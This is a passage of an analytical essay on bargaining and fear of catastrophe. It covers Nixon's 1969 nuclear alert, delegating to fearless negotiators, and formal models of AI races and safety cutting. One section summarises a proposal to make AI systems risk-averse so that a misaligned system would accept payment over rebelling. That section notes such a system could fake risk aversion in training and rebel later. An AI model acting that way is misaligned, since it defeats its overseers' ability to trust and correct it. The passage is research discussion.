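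The alert lasted from 13 to 30 October. The air force stopped bomber training flights and put more bombers on alert, the navy shadowed Soviet merchant ships on their way to North Vietnam, and in the last few days nuclear-armed B-52 bombers patrolled over Alaska. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's order to the bomber command, *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), said these actions "should be discernible to the Soviets but should not be threatening".

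That instruction shows how hard it is to feign indifference. Nixon wanted to look as if he might do anything, but his officials were still trying to avoid an accident. Burr and Kimball (2002), in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, report that Pentagon planners ruled out extra reconnaissance flights near the Soviet Union because of the risk of incidents. The remaining signals were ones that a cautious government could also send, so they were weak evidence of recklessness.

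The alert was still dangerous because it overlapped with a worldwide exercise in which commanders practised using nuclear weapons. An official at the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that if the Soviets intercepted a threatening practice message while they were watching real American forces prepare, it "could cause a hazardous situation". The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so Laird limited the exercise to officials in the Washington area.

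Nixon also had less control over the alert than he might have expected. *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, an article by Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri, reports that officials resisted or ignored some of his orders, while commanders carried out others more vigorously when this suited their organisations. Nobody had told the commanders the purpose of the alert, so they could not have tailored their actions to it.

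The Soviet Union barely reacted. *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2011) cites a CIA memorandum from 27 October that found no sign of acute Soviet concern. Soviet forces did make some unusual moves, but American analysts couldn't tell what had prompted them. In one assessment, which the National Security Archive has published, they doubted that a move in the Far East was a response, because it came less than two hours after the bombers stopped their training flights, and they attributed another move to Soviet interest in the exercise. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, later wrote that it was hard to measure the alert's success because he didn't know its objectives.

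Sagan and Suri (2003) conclude that the alert "produced the worst of all worlds" because it was both ineffective and dangerous. North Vietnam did not change its position, and Nixon and Kissinger fell back on slowly withdrawing American troops while strengthening South Vietnam's army.

Historians still disagree about what the alert was for. The State Department's historians, who had full access to the classified record, found no definitive explanation. They noted that Nixon may instead have meant to deter the Soviet Union from attacking China during the two countries' border dispute. If so, the alert was not an attempt to seem mad over Vietnam, and its failure there is weaker evidence against that tactic. The best evidence for the Vietnam explanation is the diary of Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. On 17 October, Haldeman recorded Kissinger saying he had signals going around the world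 to try to "jar" the Soviets and North Vietnam.

It is also unclear how much of Nixon's boldness was an act. His staff had drawn up nuclear options, so he may have been more willing to use force than a pure bluffer. But he let his own deadline pass without attacking, which would have given an opponent who already doubted his threats another reason to doubt the next one.

### Leaders with a reputation for madness

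In a 2021 study, McManus used press coverage to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness, and compared how they and other leaders fared in international disputes. The reputation generally made it harder to deter challenges. It sometimes hurt leaders in crises too, although under some conditions it helped. The study can't separate feigned madness from real madness, and leaders who gain such a reputation may differ from others in ways that also affect their disputes.

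Experiments avoid part of this problem, because the researcher decides which leader the participants read about. Joshua Schwartz published five survey experiments in 2023 and found more evidence for the strategy than most earlier work had. Seeming mad gave a leader a limited advantage over foreign adversaries, but the leader lost significant support at home. Survey participants risk nothing when they answer, however, so they may respond differently from a government deciding whether to give in to a nuclear threat.

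Feigned indifference causes particular problems at home. A president who privately worries about an AI catastrophe but publicly says it doesn't trouble him will alarm voters who share his worry. He can't easily reassure them that he is only pretending, because his rival would hear it too.

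## Choosing leaders and rules that are less afraid

A rival has little reason to believe a frightened government that claims to be calm. The government can do better by appointing a negotiator who really is calm, because the rival must then bargain with someone who would refuse a poor offer. Economists call this strategic delegation, which means choosing a negotiator whose preferences differ from one's own in order to get better terms. It is a form of cultivated indifference, because the negotiator's lack of fear is real. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, credits Thomas Schelling with discussing the idea in 1956, decades before other economists built formal models of it.

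### Appointing a fearless negotiator

Suppose two publics face the race used in earlier examples. Both put the race risk at 0.1, the loss from a catastrophe at 1 and the value of a race that ends well at 0.3, so racing is worth 0.17 to each. If both send negotiators who share their views, each gets 0.50 of the unit.

Now the first public appoints a negotiator with L = 0. Racing is worth 0.27 to her, so she has less to lose if the talks fail. The rival can see this, and the share formula gives her 1/2 + (0.27 − 0.17)/2 = 0.55. Her public gets that share and also avoids the catastrophe, which it still fears as much as before.

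The other public can do the same. The table shows the first public's share.

| First public's negotiator | Rival's negotiator shares its public's fear | Rival's negotiator is fearless |
|---|---|---|
| Shares its public's fear | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Fearless | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Each public does better by appointing a fearless negotiator, whichever kind the other side appoints, so both appoint one. The terms return to 0.50 each, but both sides are now led by people who don't mind a catastrophe.

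The gain from being the only public to delegate is pL/2, so the more a public fears a catastrophe, the more it gains by appointing a negotiator who doesn't. If both publics had L = 10, the first to appoint such a negotiator would raise its share from half the unit to all of it.

A public could go further and choose someone who is also overconfident. A negotiator who sees no risk, and values racing at 0.6 because she is sure of winning, would get 0.715 against a rival who shares his public's fear. But if both publics choose negotiators like her, no deal can satisfy both negotiators, and the result is a race that each public values at 0.17.

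Delegation works only if the rival knows how much risk the negotiator is willing to take. If it can't tell, it will make the offer it would have made to her public, and she will either accept that offer or turn down a deal her public wanted. The appointment also has to be hard to reverse, because her public may want to replace her with someone more cautious when the talks stall.

### Rules instead of people

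A government can get the same effect from a rule. If it requires its officials to ignore any danger that experts consider less than 20% likely, they must treat a 10% race risk as zero. This raises their fallback to 0.30 and their share to 0.565, whatever they privately feel.

Ratification is a more familiar rule. In Harstad's account, requiring a legislature to approve a treaty makes no difference if the legislature would accept the terms its government would have reached anyway. If it is more demanding, the other country has to offer just enough to satisfy it. For example, if one legislature will reject anything below 0.6 of the unit, its country gets 0.6. If both insist on 0.6, there is no treaty, even though both governments would accept an even split.

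Countries can partly choose how demanding their legislatures are. Under the American fast-track procedure, for example, Congress agrees to accept or reject a trade agreement without amending it. Harstad explains that if two countries both choose their thresholds and are nearly certain which demands are compatible, they end up close to the even split that Nash's rule would have given them. If they remain uncertain, each still has a reason to demand more, and some talks fail.

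### Voters and environmental treaties

The share formula treats a pause as fixed in size, so that the parties can only accept or refuse it, but governments would also bargain over how strict the pause should be. Economists have studied this kind of bargaining in the case of pollution, where each country's restraint benefits the others.

*International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting* (Buchholz, Haupt and Peters, 2005) is the closest parallel to the AI case. It finds that voters have a reason to support candidates who are less green than they are. In the extreme case of global pollution, which harms everyone wherever it comes from, the elected politicians ignore the environment and their treaty achieves nothing. Voters can be better off if their governments cannot negotiate, since they may then elect greener politicians and suffer less pollution.

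Harstad's simpler model shows how this can happen. Suppose each unit of restraint by either of two countries is worth 1 to each, and restraint costs a country half the square of the amount. Acting alone, each country restrains itself by 1 unit, because restraining itself further would cost it more than it gained. Acting together, they would each choose 2 units. Suppose a voter can send a delegate who finds each unit of restraint costlier by 1 than she does. That delegate will agree to only 1 unit. The table shows what the voter in the first country gets.

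| First country's delegate | Rival's delegate is like-minded | Rival's delegate is reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Reluctant | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Each country does better by sending a reluctant delegate, whatever the other does. When both do, each voter gets 1.5, the same as with no treaty and no delegates. If the reluctant delegates also run their countries and the talks break down, they don't restrain themselves at all, and each voter gets 0. Voters then need a treaty just to get back to 1.5.

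An AI catastrophe that would kill people everywhere resembles global pollution in this respect. But restraint is harder to measure in AI than in emissions, and one country's restraint may do little good if a third country keeps racing.

Wangler, Altamirano-Cabrera and Weikard (2011), in *The Political Economy of International Environmental Agreements*, describe the assumptions that Buchholz and colleagues made. Two countries are identical, and in each the median voter, whose views are in the middle of the range of opinion, decides the election. The politicians then bargain over economic activity and payments between the countries, and reach the Nash bargaining solution. Any treaty they agree on is binding, and without one each government does what is best for itself.

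Some of these assumptions would be hard to satisfy in AI talks. The United States and China are not identical, and only the United States chooses its leaders in competitive national elections. The assumption that a treaty is binding also rules out cheating, which is one of the main obstacles to a pause.

### Delegates who care more than their voters

Other models qualify the result, and a few reverse it. *Does Strategic Voting Undermine the Success of an International Environmental Agreement?* drops the assumption that the countries are identical and rules out payments between them. One country then elects a government greener than its median voter, the other elects one less green than its median voter, and the treaty still reduces pollution compared with no cooperation.

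*Strategic Delegation in the Formation of Modest International Environmental Agreements* (Spycher and Winkler, 2020) surveys several more models. In Roelfsema's, countries set their policies without bargaining and dirty production can move abroad. Voters who care strongly about the environment may then choose someone greener than themselves, but not when pollution is fully global. Hattori found that voters prefer less green leaders if one government's strictness leads the other to relax, and greener ones if it leads the other to become stricter too. A voter who expected a rival to answer an AI slowdown with its own would thus have a reason to want a cautious leader.

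Spycher and Winkler's own model produces the most hopeful result. It concerns modest treaties, which require members to count only part of the harm they do to one another. If a treaty counts half the harm, a country can offset this by appointing a delegate who cares twice as much about harm as its citizens do. When the delegates also decide whether to join, the treaty seems modest enough to them that every country signs, and the citizens get everything they wanted. When the citizens decide on membership before choosing delegates, appointing such delegates makes the treaty strict again, which deters countries from joining.

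Their delegates' preferences are public knowledge, as in most models of this kind. Without that assumption, both the hopeful and the gloomy results would change.

Harstad also argues for appointing someone who cares more because other countries will trust that leader's promise. In his model, a country that cheats gains for one period and risks discovery, after which cooperation ends. Suppose the two countries above each value a period at nine-tenths of the one before. A leader who shares the voters' preferences will keep to 2 units of restraint if cheating carries at least an 11% chance of discovery. For a leader who finds each unit 0.2 more costly, the chance must be at least 29%, and for one who finds it 0.2 less costly, only 5%. So if inspectors have a 20% chance of catching a cheat, the other country can trust all of these leaders except the one who finds restraint more costly.

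In AI talks, this works against a fearless delegate unless inspection is very good.

### Why a fearless delegate might not help

The rival can also try waiting for the fearless negotiator's own public to dismiss her. Suppose she holds out for 0.55 while the rival offers 0.50. Her public would much rather accept 0.50 than race, and each month of deadlock prolongs the danger, so it will probably dismiss her if it can. A rival that expects this has no reason to offer 0.55.

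Delegating to a fearless person is most effective when that person is the head of government, because a president with a fixed term is much harder to remove than an envoy, who can lose her post in a day. But the head of government also controls the country's safety regulators. A specialist negotiator would be less dangerous at home but would give the rival less reason to concede.

The rival may also find something the delegate wants but her public doesn't. A leader who doesn't worry about a catastrophe might care a great deal about hosting the signing ceremony, and could give up chips to host it.

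Voters mostly choose leaders for reasons that have nothing to do with treaties. Wangler and colleagues point out that the median voter theorem makes restrictive assumptions, including that politics has only one dimension. Someone who votes for a candidate because of her tax policy may unintentionally get a leader who is relaxed about AI. This weakens the claim that voters deliberately cultivate indifference. It doesn't change what happens at the talks, since a rival has to deal with a fearless leader however she came to office.

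Finally, a fearless delegate may refuse a deal that her public would have gladly accepted. Suppose that failed talks lead to the race, which is worth 0.17 to the public. Appointing her to raise the public's share from 0.50 to 0.55 is then worthwhile only if it adds less than about 13 percentage points to the chance of failure. If both sides appoint fearless delegates, neither gets better terms, and an added 13-point risk of failure would lose each public about 0.04 on average.

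Konrad and Morath (2016) found something similar in a model where one party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and evolution, instead of a voter, selects the bargainers. The most successful responders reject some offers that would leave them better off than no deal. This may lead proposers to make more generous offers, but trade breaks down more often.

### Toughness that spreads by itself

Evolutionary models suggest that organisations could become less afraid without anyone planning it. Whatever makes people successful becomes more common if others copy them or organisations promote them, so this kind of evolution doesn't require genes.

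Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, imagine a population whose members differ in toughness and meet at random to bargain. Each can see how tough the other is. People make concessions to a tough opponent, so toughness can increase what a person actually gets, and it spreads. For an important class of bargaining rules, the population ends up only moderately tough.

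As with appointed negotiators, toughness has to be visible. Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Responders who reject low offers die out under selection unless the proposer can directly observe that they are committed to rejecting them. In another game Poulsen analysed, where both players make demands, tough behaviour survives and can waste almost all of the gain available to the players.

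Even moderate toughness can be harmful. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) applies the same reasoning to war, using a model in which preferences about fighting can differ from what fighting is worth in resources. In the model, irrationally tough players get better bargains but end up in more conflict, and the biases that evolve inevitably lead to some fighting.

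### Contests with one winner

People who compete for a single prize might seem to need a taste for gambling, even if they never bargain. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) tested this idea mathematically in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*. In their first model, a large population divides at random into groups, and each member plays a lottery. Only the member with the highest result in each group has offspring, who play the same lottery as their parent.

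One example compares a certain payoff of 1 with a gamble that also averages 1, paying 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. In a group of two, the player with the certain payoff wins two times out of three, so evolution favours caution. In a group of five, a single gambler among four cautious players wins a third of the time, well above an equal share of one fifth. A single cautious player among four gamblers wins only if all four gambles fail, which happens slightly less than a fifth of the time. Gamblers therefore take over in the larger group.

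Dekel and Scotchmer prove that, in large enough groups, the lottery with the best chance of an extremely good result wins. In small groups, the winning lottery need not be the riskier one.

The result is weaker in their second model, where the whole population competes in one contest. Their guarantee that a gamble will dominate then holds only if the population is large and the gamble might produce a result that the safer choice could never reach. They developed the theory to explain why male animals might take more risks than females, and describe the evidence for that application as indirect.

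In a group of two, such as two governments racing each other, caution can win. AI companies are more numerous, so they are closer to the larger groups in which gamblers take over. But they also all compete at once for many of the same customers and investors, as in the second model. In that case, skipping safety tests would guarantee a company an advantage only if it let the company build something that a careful company never could.

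None of these lotteries can kill all the players. Suppose a reckless strategy wins most contests but carries a 2% chance each year of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The strategy will look successful until the catastrophe happens, so others will copy it.

### Who rises, who leaves and who gets money

Selection can make an organisation less afraid only if its members differ in how afraid they are, the less afraid do better, and their successors resemble them. A foreign ministry probably meets the first condition and may meet the second, since diplomats who return with good terms are likely to be promoted. But ministries negotiate few treaties on AI, so they would mostly promote people for toughness on issues like tariffs or fishing rights, and those people may still be terrified of an AI catastrophe.

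Rivals can observe negotiators more easily than they can observe most officials. Diplomats study their counterparts' careers and may face the same people for years, so Poulsen's condition could hold for a few senior figures.

AI companies could change faster because people constantly join and leave them. Suppose 40% of a company's staff worry about catastrophe, and 40% of its new recruits do too. If 20% of the worried staff leave each year, but only 10% of the others, the worried proportion will gradually fall to 25%, even if the company never changes its hiring policy. If existing staff prefer recruits who think as they do, it will fall further. Worried employees who resign publicly also show rivals that the remaining staff are less afraid.

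But worried employees may also stay because they think they can do more good from inside the company, or leave to start a more cautious one.

Investment can also select which strategies spread. Investors who back many companies and expect most of their profit from one of them would multiply whatever strategy won last time, as the winner's offspring do in Dekel and Scotchmer's model. Whether that strategy was reckless depends on why the winner won. If customers valued reliability, a careful company could attract the most capital, and its habits would spread.

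### Making the other side easier to satisfy

So far, each party has wanted to be less afraid than its opponent. A developer negotiating with its own AI system would want the system to be the risk-averse one. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse in case one turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. A misaligned system might consider rebelling, and the developer could offer to pay it to cooperate instead.

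If the system is risk-neutral and thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of capturing the universe's resources, the developer would have to promise it more than half of them. Forethought's running example is a risk-averse system with the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. This utility can never exceed 1, so a 50% chance of everything is worth at most 0.5. A payment of $394 has a utility of about 0.98, so if the system thinks there is a 51% chance that the developer will pay, the offer is worth slightly more than 0.5 and the system would prefer it to rebelling. The $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day if the system discounts future payments at 10% a year.

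This is a very strong form of the bargaining disadvantage in the 1981 theorem. The system settles for almost nothing because its alternative is a gamble that could turn out terribly by its own standards.

The system doesn't need to be that risk-averse. With a coefficient 10,000 times smaller, it would be close to risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000 and would want about $3.94 million. Extreme risk aversion causes a different problem, because the system would rather steal $10 with near certainty than work for a larger payment that might not come.

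The scheme fails if the system thinks its rebellion is more likely to succeed than the developer is to pay. A system that was 99% sure of winning would reject any sum unless it was more than 99% sure the developer would pay. Forethought therefore expects the scheme to work best on less powerful systems, which might then help make later ones safe.

Forethought also concedes that risk aversion learned from small gambles may not carry over to a chance of taking over the world. It suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, and reports early experiments in which risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly. A system that already had ambitious goals could also fake risk aversion during training and rebel later. This is the opposite of the distortion game, in which governments have a reason to pretend to be bold.

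A company that used a risk-averse AI system to negotiate might expect poor terms. Forethought proposes designing the system's pay so that it acts as if it were risk-neutral about the company's money, as hedge funds do with traders who are cautious about their own. The same method could make a nervous diplomat bolder about trade or chips. It would do much less to change her attitude to an AI catastrophe, because a bonus would be no use to her afterwards.

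## What lost fear does to safety decisions

If a head of government isn't afraid, or if calm people get promoted everywhere, the people who decide how carefully to build AI systems will be less afraid too. How much less careful this makes them depends on how they weigh safety against speed.

### One developer choosing its speed

Suppose a developer chooses how fast to work, s. Speed brings a benefit of bs but creates a probability of catastrophe, or hazard, of cs², so each increase in speed adds more danger than the one before. If its catastrophe loss is L, the developer maximises

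bs − cs²L.

The developer's best speed is b/(2cL), and the hazard at that speed is b²/(4cL²). If the developer feels only half the loss, its speed doubles and the hazard quadruples. With b and c both at 0.2, a developer with L = 1 accepts a hazard of 5%, and one with L = 0.5 accepts 20%. Speed and hazard rise by the same factors if the developer fears a catastrophe just as much but believes speed is half as dangerous as it is.

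Suppose this developer is also negotiating with a rival to end a race that has a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that a deal would let each side choose its own speed on any work still allowed. Halving its L raises its share of the gain by 0.025, but by its original valuation, its own haste leaves it 0.05 worse off. Before, speed was worth 0.10 to it and the hazard reduced its payoff by 0.05. Afterwards, the benefit and the loss are both 0.20 and cancel out.

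The table shows the effect of smaller changes too. The last column is the extra expected loss to a rival with L = 1.

| Loss the developer feels | Hazard | Gain in the talks | Cost of its own haste | Cost to the rival of that haste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 6.2% | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| 0.77 | 8.4% | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.034 |
| 0.62 | 13% | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.080 |
| 0.50 | 20% | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.150 |

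A developer benefits from shedding a little of its fear, because going slightly faster than its best speed hardly affects it, while its gain in the talks grows in proportion to the fear it sheds. A calculating developer would shed about 23% of its fear, and the harm to the rival would be nearly five times the developer's net gain.

Halving its fear could also look worthwhile to the developer if the race risk were above 20%, because the gain in the talks would exceed 0.05, or if speed mattered less to it (b = 0.1), because it would lose only about 0.013 through haste. A very frightened developer has even more to gain. With L = 10, it works so slowly that the hazard is only 0.05%. Halving its fear raises the hazard to 0.2%, and it loses 0.005 as a result, but its share of the deal rises by 0.25.

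The developer may also misjudge the trade because its valuation has changed. Once it feels a loss of only 0.5, it thinks working faster has made it 0.025 better off. It adds the 0.025 from the talks and counts a total gain of 0.05, but by its original valuation it has lost 0.025.

Lost caution adds danger whether or not the parties reach a deal, and it would do so even if they had never negotiated. When rivals' claims of toughness make talks break down, the parties lose the deal. A fearless party whose demands wreck the talks suffers both harms, since it loses the deal and then enters the race with less reason to be careful.

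### Rivals who trade safety for speed

A real developer also has to consider what its rivals will do. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, was the first formal model of an AI race to include this. In the model, competing teams choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the team with the best performance is certain to win. According to Roussel and colleagues, the paper shows that competition and knowing too much about a rival's progress both make teams skimp on safety.

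*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. Two states each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding disaster if that state wins. A higher level also slows the state down. A state gets 1 for winning safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins safely, it gets a payoff between 0 and 1, which is lower when there is more enmity between the two.

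In the model, states cut safety most when they know they are close in capability. If they learn that one is far ahead, both cut less. On balance, telling everyone how capable each state is makes the race safer, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. When neither state knows its own capability and both are already cutting corners, doubling the enmity between them halves the level of safety.

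Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with the first atomic bomb. Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and urged the American government to allow time for more calculations. These showed that the danger was remote, though Teller and some colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. Fear of a catastrophe led to some extra checking, but the government pressed ahead, partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got with its own bomb.

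In this model, a disaster is no worse than losing to a completely hostile rival, because both are worth 0. To see the effect of fear, we can borrow an assumption from Roussel and colleagues that a disaster costs each state an amount C, where a safe win is worth 1. Suppose the two states are equally capable and completely hostile, and that giving up a tenth of full safety raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. The table shows the safety levels at which neither state would want to change its own.

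| First state's C | Second state's C | First state's safety | Second state's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

When the first state's fear falls to C = 0, where it still thinks a disaster is as bad as defeat, it cuts its safety to 0.63, which gives it a 60% chance of winning. The second state's fear is unchanged, but it cuts its own safety to 0.73 because its rival is now likely to win with a dangerous system, which gives it more reason to win the race itself. The first state's payoff, by its original valuation, falls from 0.50 to 0.04, and the second state's falls from 0.50 to −0.04.

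One side's recklessness has an even stronger effect in a model by Polborn (2025). All players end up equally reckless, even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of recklessness can last.

Economists disagree about whether more competitors make this worse. In Polborn's model, extra players make everyone less reckless. But in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when an industry's total resources are fixed, dividing them among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can, even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

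### When a small change in fear ends a pause

In the models so far, safety falls gradually as fear does. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, however, each state can only race or pause, so losing some fear doesn't change a state's choice until its fear falls below a threshold. For evenly matched states, the thresholds are a C of about 1.6 for pausing jointly and about 8.9 for pausing alone.

The next table applies their formulas to evenly matched states and to a race in which one state has a 90% chance of winning if both make the same choice. Both states have the same C.

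| C | Evenly matched | One state far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | both race | both race |
| 3 | both pause or both race | the leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 5 | both pause or both race | both pause |
| 10 | both pause | both pause |

Where the table gives two outcomes, each state prefers a joint pause but will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Roussel and colleagues suggest that diplomacy would matter most in these cases.

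A state that is far ahead can pause because the laggard would probably lose even if it raced. With C = 3, the leader pauses while the laggard races, and the chance of a catastrophe is about 5%. If the leader's C drops to 0.5, both race, and the chance rises to 15%.

Each threshold concerns only one state's choice, so the formulas also apply when the states' fears differ. Suppose two evenly matched states both have C = 5 and have agreed to pause. If one state's C falls to 1, it will race whatever the other does, and the other will then race too. The chance of a catastrophe rises from zero to 15%, although the other state's fear has not changed. If the other state had C = 10 instead, it would keep pausing, but the chance of a catastrophe would still be about 12%, because the racing state would probably win.

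The thresholds also depend on how much the loser gets. If the loser still got 30% of what the winner gets, the thresholds would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. States that expected to coexist tolerably well could therefore lose more of their fear before a pause collapsed.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when the players deploy their systems. If this is right, lost fear would be harmless.

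Two players each decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. Deploying it costs I. With probability π the system is safe, and whoever deployed it wins a prize of V. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe in which each player loses D. In the simplest case, the player that comes second wins nothing. Going first is then worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, while going second is worth −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same either way, so the advantage of going first is πV − I.

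Suppose the prize is 3, the cost of deploying is 1, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe.

| Loss from a catastrophe, D | Going first | Going second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| 20 | −2.6 | −4.0 | 1.4 |

In the last row, a player deploys the system even though it expects to lose 2.6, because it would lose 4.0 if its rival deployed first. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". The region runs from 1.25 to 6.25 when D = 20, and its upper end rises to 26.25 when D = 100. A worse catastrophe therefore makes more deployments harmful to the player that carries them out, but it doesn't delay deployment.

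Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not strike first can expect to avoid the war. The more destructive the war would be, the more reason the country has to wait. In Tan's AI race, waiting offers no such protection, because the rival will deploy instead.

Tan assumes that both players have the same loss, D, and leaves unequal losses for later work. But each player's own loss appears in both of the payoffs it compares, so a fearless player and a frightened one would deploy at the same point. Losing fear would therefore not make a player less cautious. Tan similarly concludes that gaining fear would not make a player more cautious, and predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race.

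In one case in Tan's model, a frightened player is more dangerous than a fearless one. Suppose a player thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's is 80% likely to be. Its reason to go first then grows stronger as D rises. If the prize is worth 1 and deploying costs 1, a player with D = 0 would hold back, since it would lose 0.1 on average by going first. With D = 20, going first is 1.9 better than letting the rival do it. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of several company heads who say they compete because their rivals are less careful. Such a company might slow down if it lost its fear.

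Fear also restrains a player in the other exception, where reliable monitoring shows that a rival is a long way from being able to deploy. The leader no longer has to worry about coming second, so it can compare deploying now with waiting, and D counts in full. A leader that had lost its fear would take risks that a frightened leader would avoid.

### When the danger slows both sides

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that enough danger can restrain a race between two profit-seeking firms without any government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a full stop to top speed, while safety research advances steadily. There is no danger while the most advanced system stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. A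 firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

The outcome depends on the hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time. If the rate varies during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant rate that would make the race worth the same to the firms. In one of their examples, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 when it works at top speed and shrinks at a rate of 1 when its rival does. Safety research advances at half of top speed. There are then two cutoffs, at hazard rates of 0.5 and 1.0:

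- Below 0.5, the firms race. If both worked at top speed instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits would grow faster by 0.5, which outweighs the danger.
- Between 0.5 and 1.0, both racing and pacing are possible. Both firms would be better off pacing together, but neither gains by slowing down alone.
- Above 1.0, pacing is possible and a permanent race is not. A firm that slowed down while its rival raced would give up profit growth of 1.0, but if it was ahead, the danger it avoided would be worth more.

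In the example, the rate is 0.9. If the leader slows down until a rival that never slows has caught up, and then races again, it gets 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit. If it races from the start, it gets 0.3448, about 1.5% more, so it races. The leader would slow down if the rival were willing to do the same after catching up.

In this model, a firm's fear is its estimate of the hazard rate. If both firms lowered their estimate from 1.2 to 0.9, a permanent race would become possible, and if they lowered it to 0.4, a race would be certain. The model assumes the firms agree about the hazard, but the same reasoning suggests what would happen if only one lost its fear. A firm that put the rate at 0.4 would race whatever its rival did. A rival that still put it at 0.9 would then race too, while one that put it at 1.2 would have a reason to slow down for a while if it was ahead.

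Indifference to other people's losses could have a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms lose only their own profits in a disaster, and they point out that firms could sustain pacing more easily if they also cared about the harm to society. Impatience also favours racing, because the worst dangers of a race come late.

Losing some fear also makes pacing more vulnerable to secrecy, even if firms don't cross a cutoff. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, perhaps because companies use new models internally before releasing them. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds, so pacing lasts only if the delay is short. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, if the hazard rate is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety research, the longest delay that pacing can survive is about one-seventh as long at a rate of 0.6 as at 0.9.

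Even when the hazard is high, the leader in this model keeps racing if technology is already far ahead of safety research, because existing systems stay dangerous during a pause and safety would take too long to catch up. Firms that lost their fear for a few years and then regained it might find that slowing down no longer seemed worthwhile.

### Why the models disagree about fear

Whether fear restrains a race in these models depends mostly on what happens when one side holds back.

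| Model | What each side chooses | If one side holds back | Effect of losing fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emery-Xu and colleagues, with C added | Level of safety | Its own system is safer if it wins | Both sides gradually cut safety |
| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause | The rival may pause too | None until a threshold, then a pause can end |
| Tan | Whether to deploy first | The rival deploys at once, just as dangerously | None, with two exceptions |
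| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed at every moment | The rival can see it and respond | None until a cutoff, then racing becomes possible or certain |

Tan derives the result by comparing going first with going second at a single moment, which leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. In the example with D = 20, a player that goes first expects to lose 2.6, but neither player would lose anything if both held off. Tan also assumes that time spent on safety research makes a system safer, so a joint delay would reduce the danger. Two players who trusted each other would therefore wait, and the more they feared a catastrophe, the larger the prize it would take to tempt them to deploy. Tan answers that once a race is under way, a player has to expect its rival to keep accelerating.

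Fudenberg and Koh's middle range is similar, in that a firm that is sure its rival will race does best to race too, even though both would prefer to pace. The models differ most when the hazard is high. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced system, so a leader can reduce it by slowing down, even if its rival doesn't. Both firms also keep earning profits while they wait, and the firm that falls behind can catch up later. In Tan's model, the first deployment ends the game, and the loser gets nothing.

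Tan's assumptions fit a final sprint to a decisive system, in which nobody would have time to react, while Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit a longer period in which firms release one model after another and watch each other closely. Firms make most decisions about how carefully to test a model during that longer period, so the loss of fear probably matters more than Tan's result suggests. It would matter less if progress became so fast or so secret that nobody could respond to a rival's restraint.

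Tan observes that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning about extinction. This could have happened because fear cancels out, because the governments weren't very frightened, or because they were frightened but didn't trust each other, so the acceleration can't show which model is right.

There is some evidence that a lack of trust is the problem, at least for companies. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. These were only statements, and a company has little to lose by supporting a pause it doesn't expect to happen.

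### How looking fearless changes the rival's choices

A party that only pretends to be unafraid is still cautious, but its rival's caution may depend on what the rival believes about that party. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse this in *Racing to Ruin* with a different model, in which a firm that stops developing can never restart. In this model, the danger comes only from building more advanced systems, so it ends when both firms have stopped.

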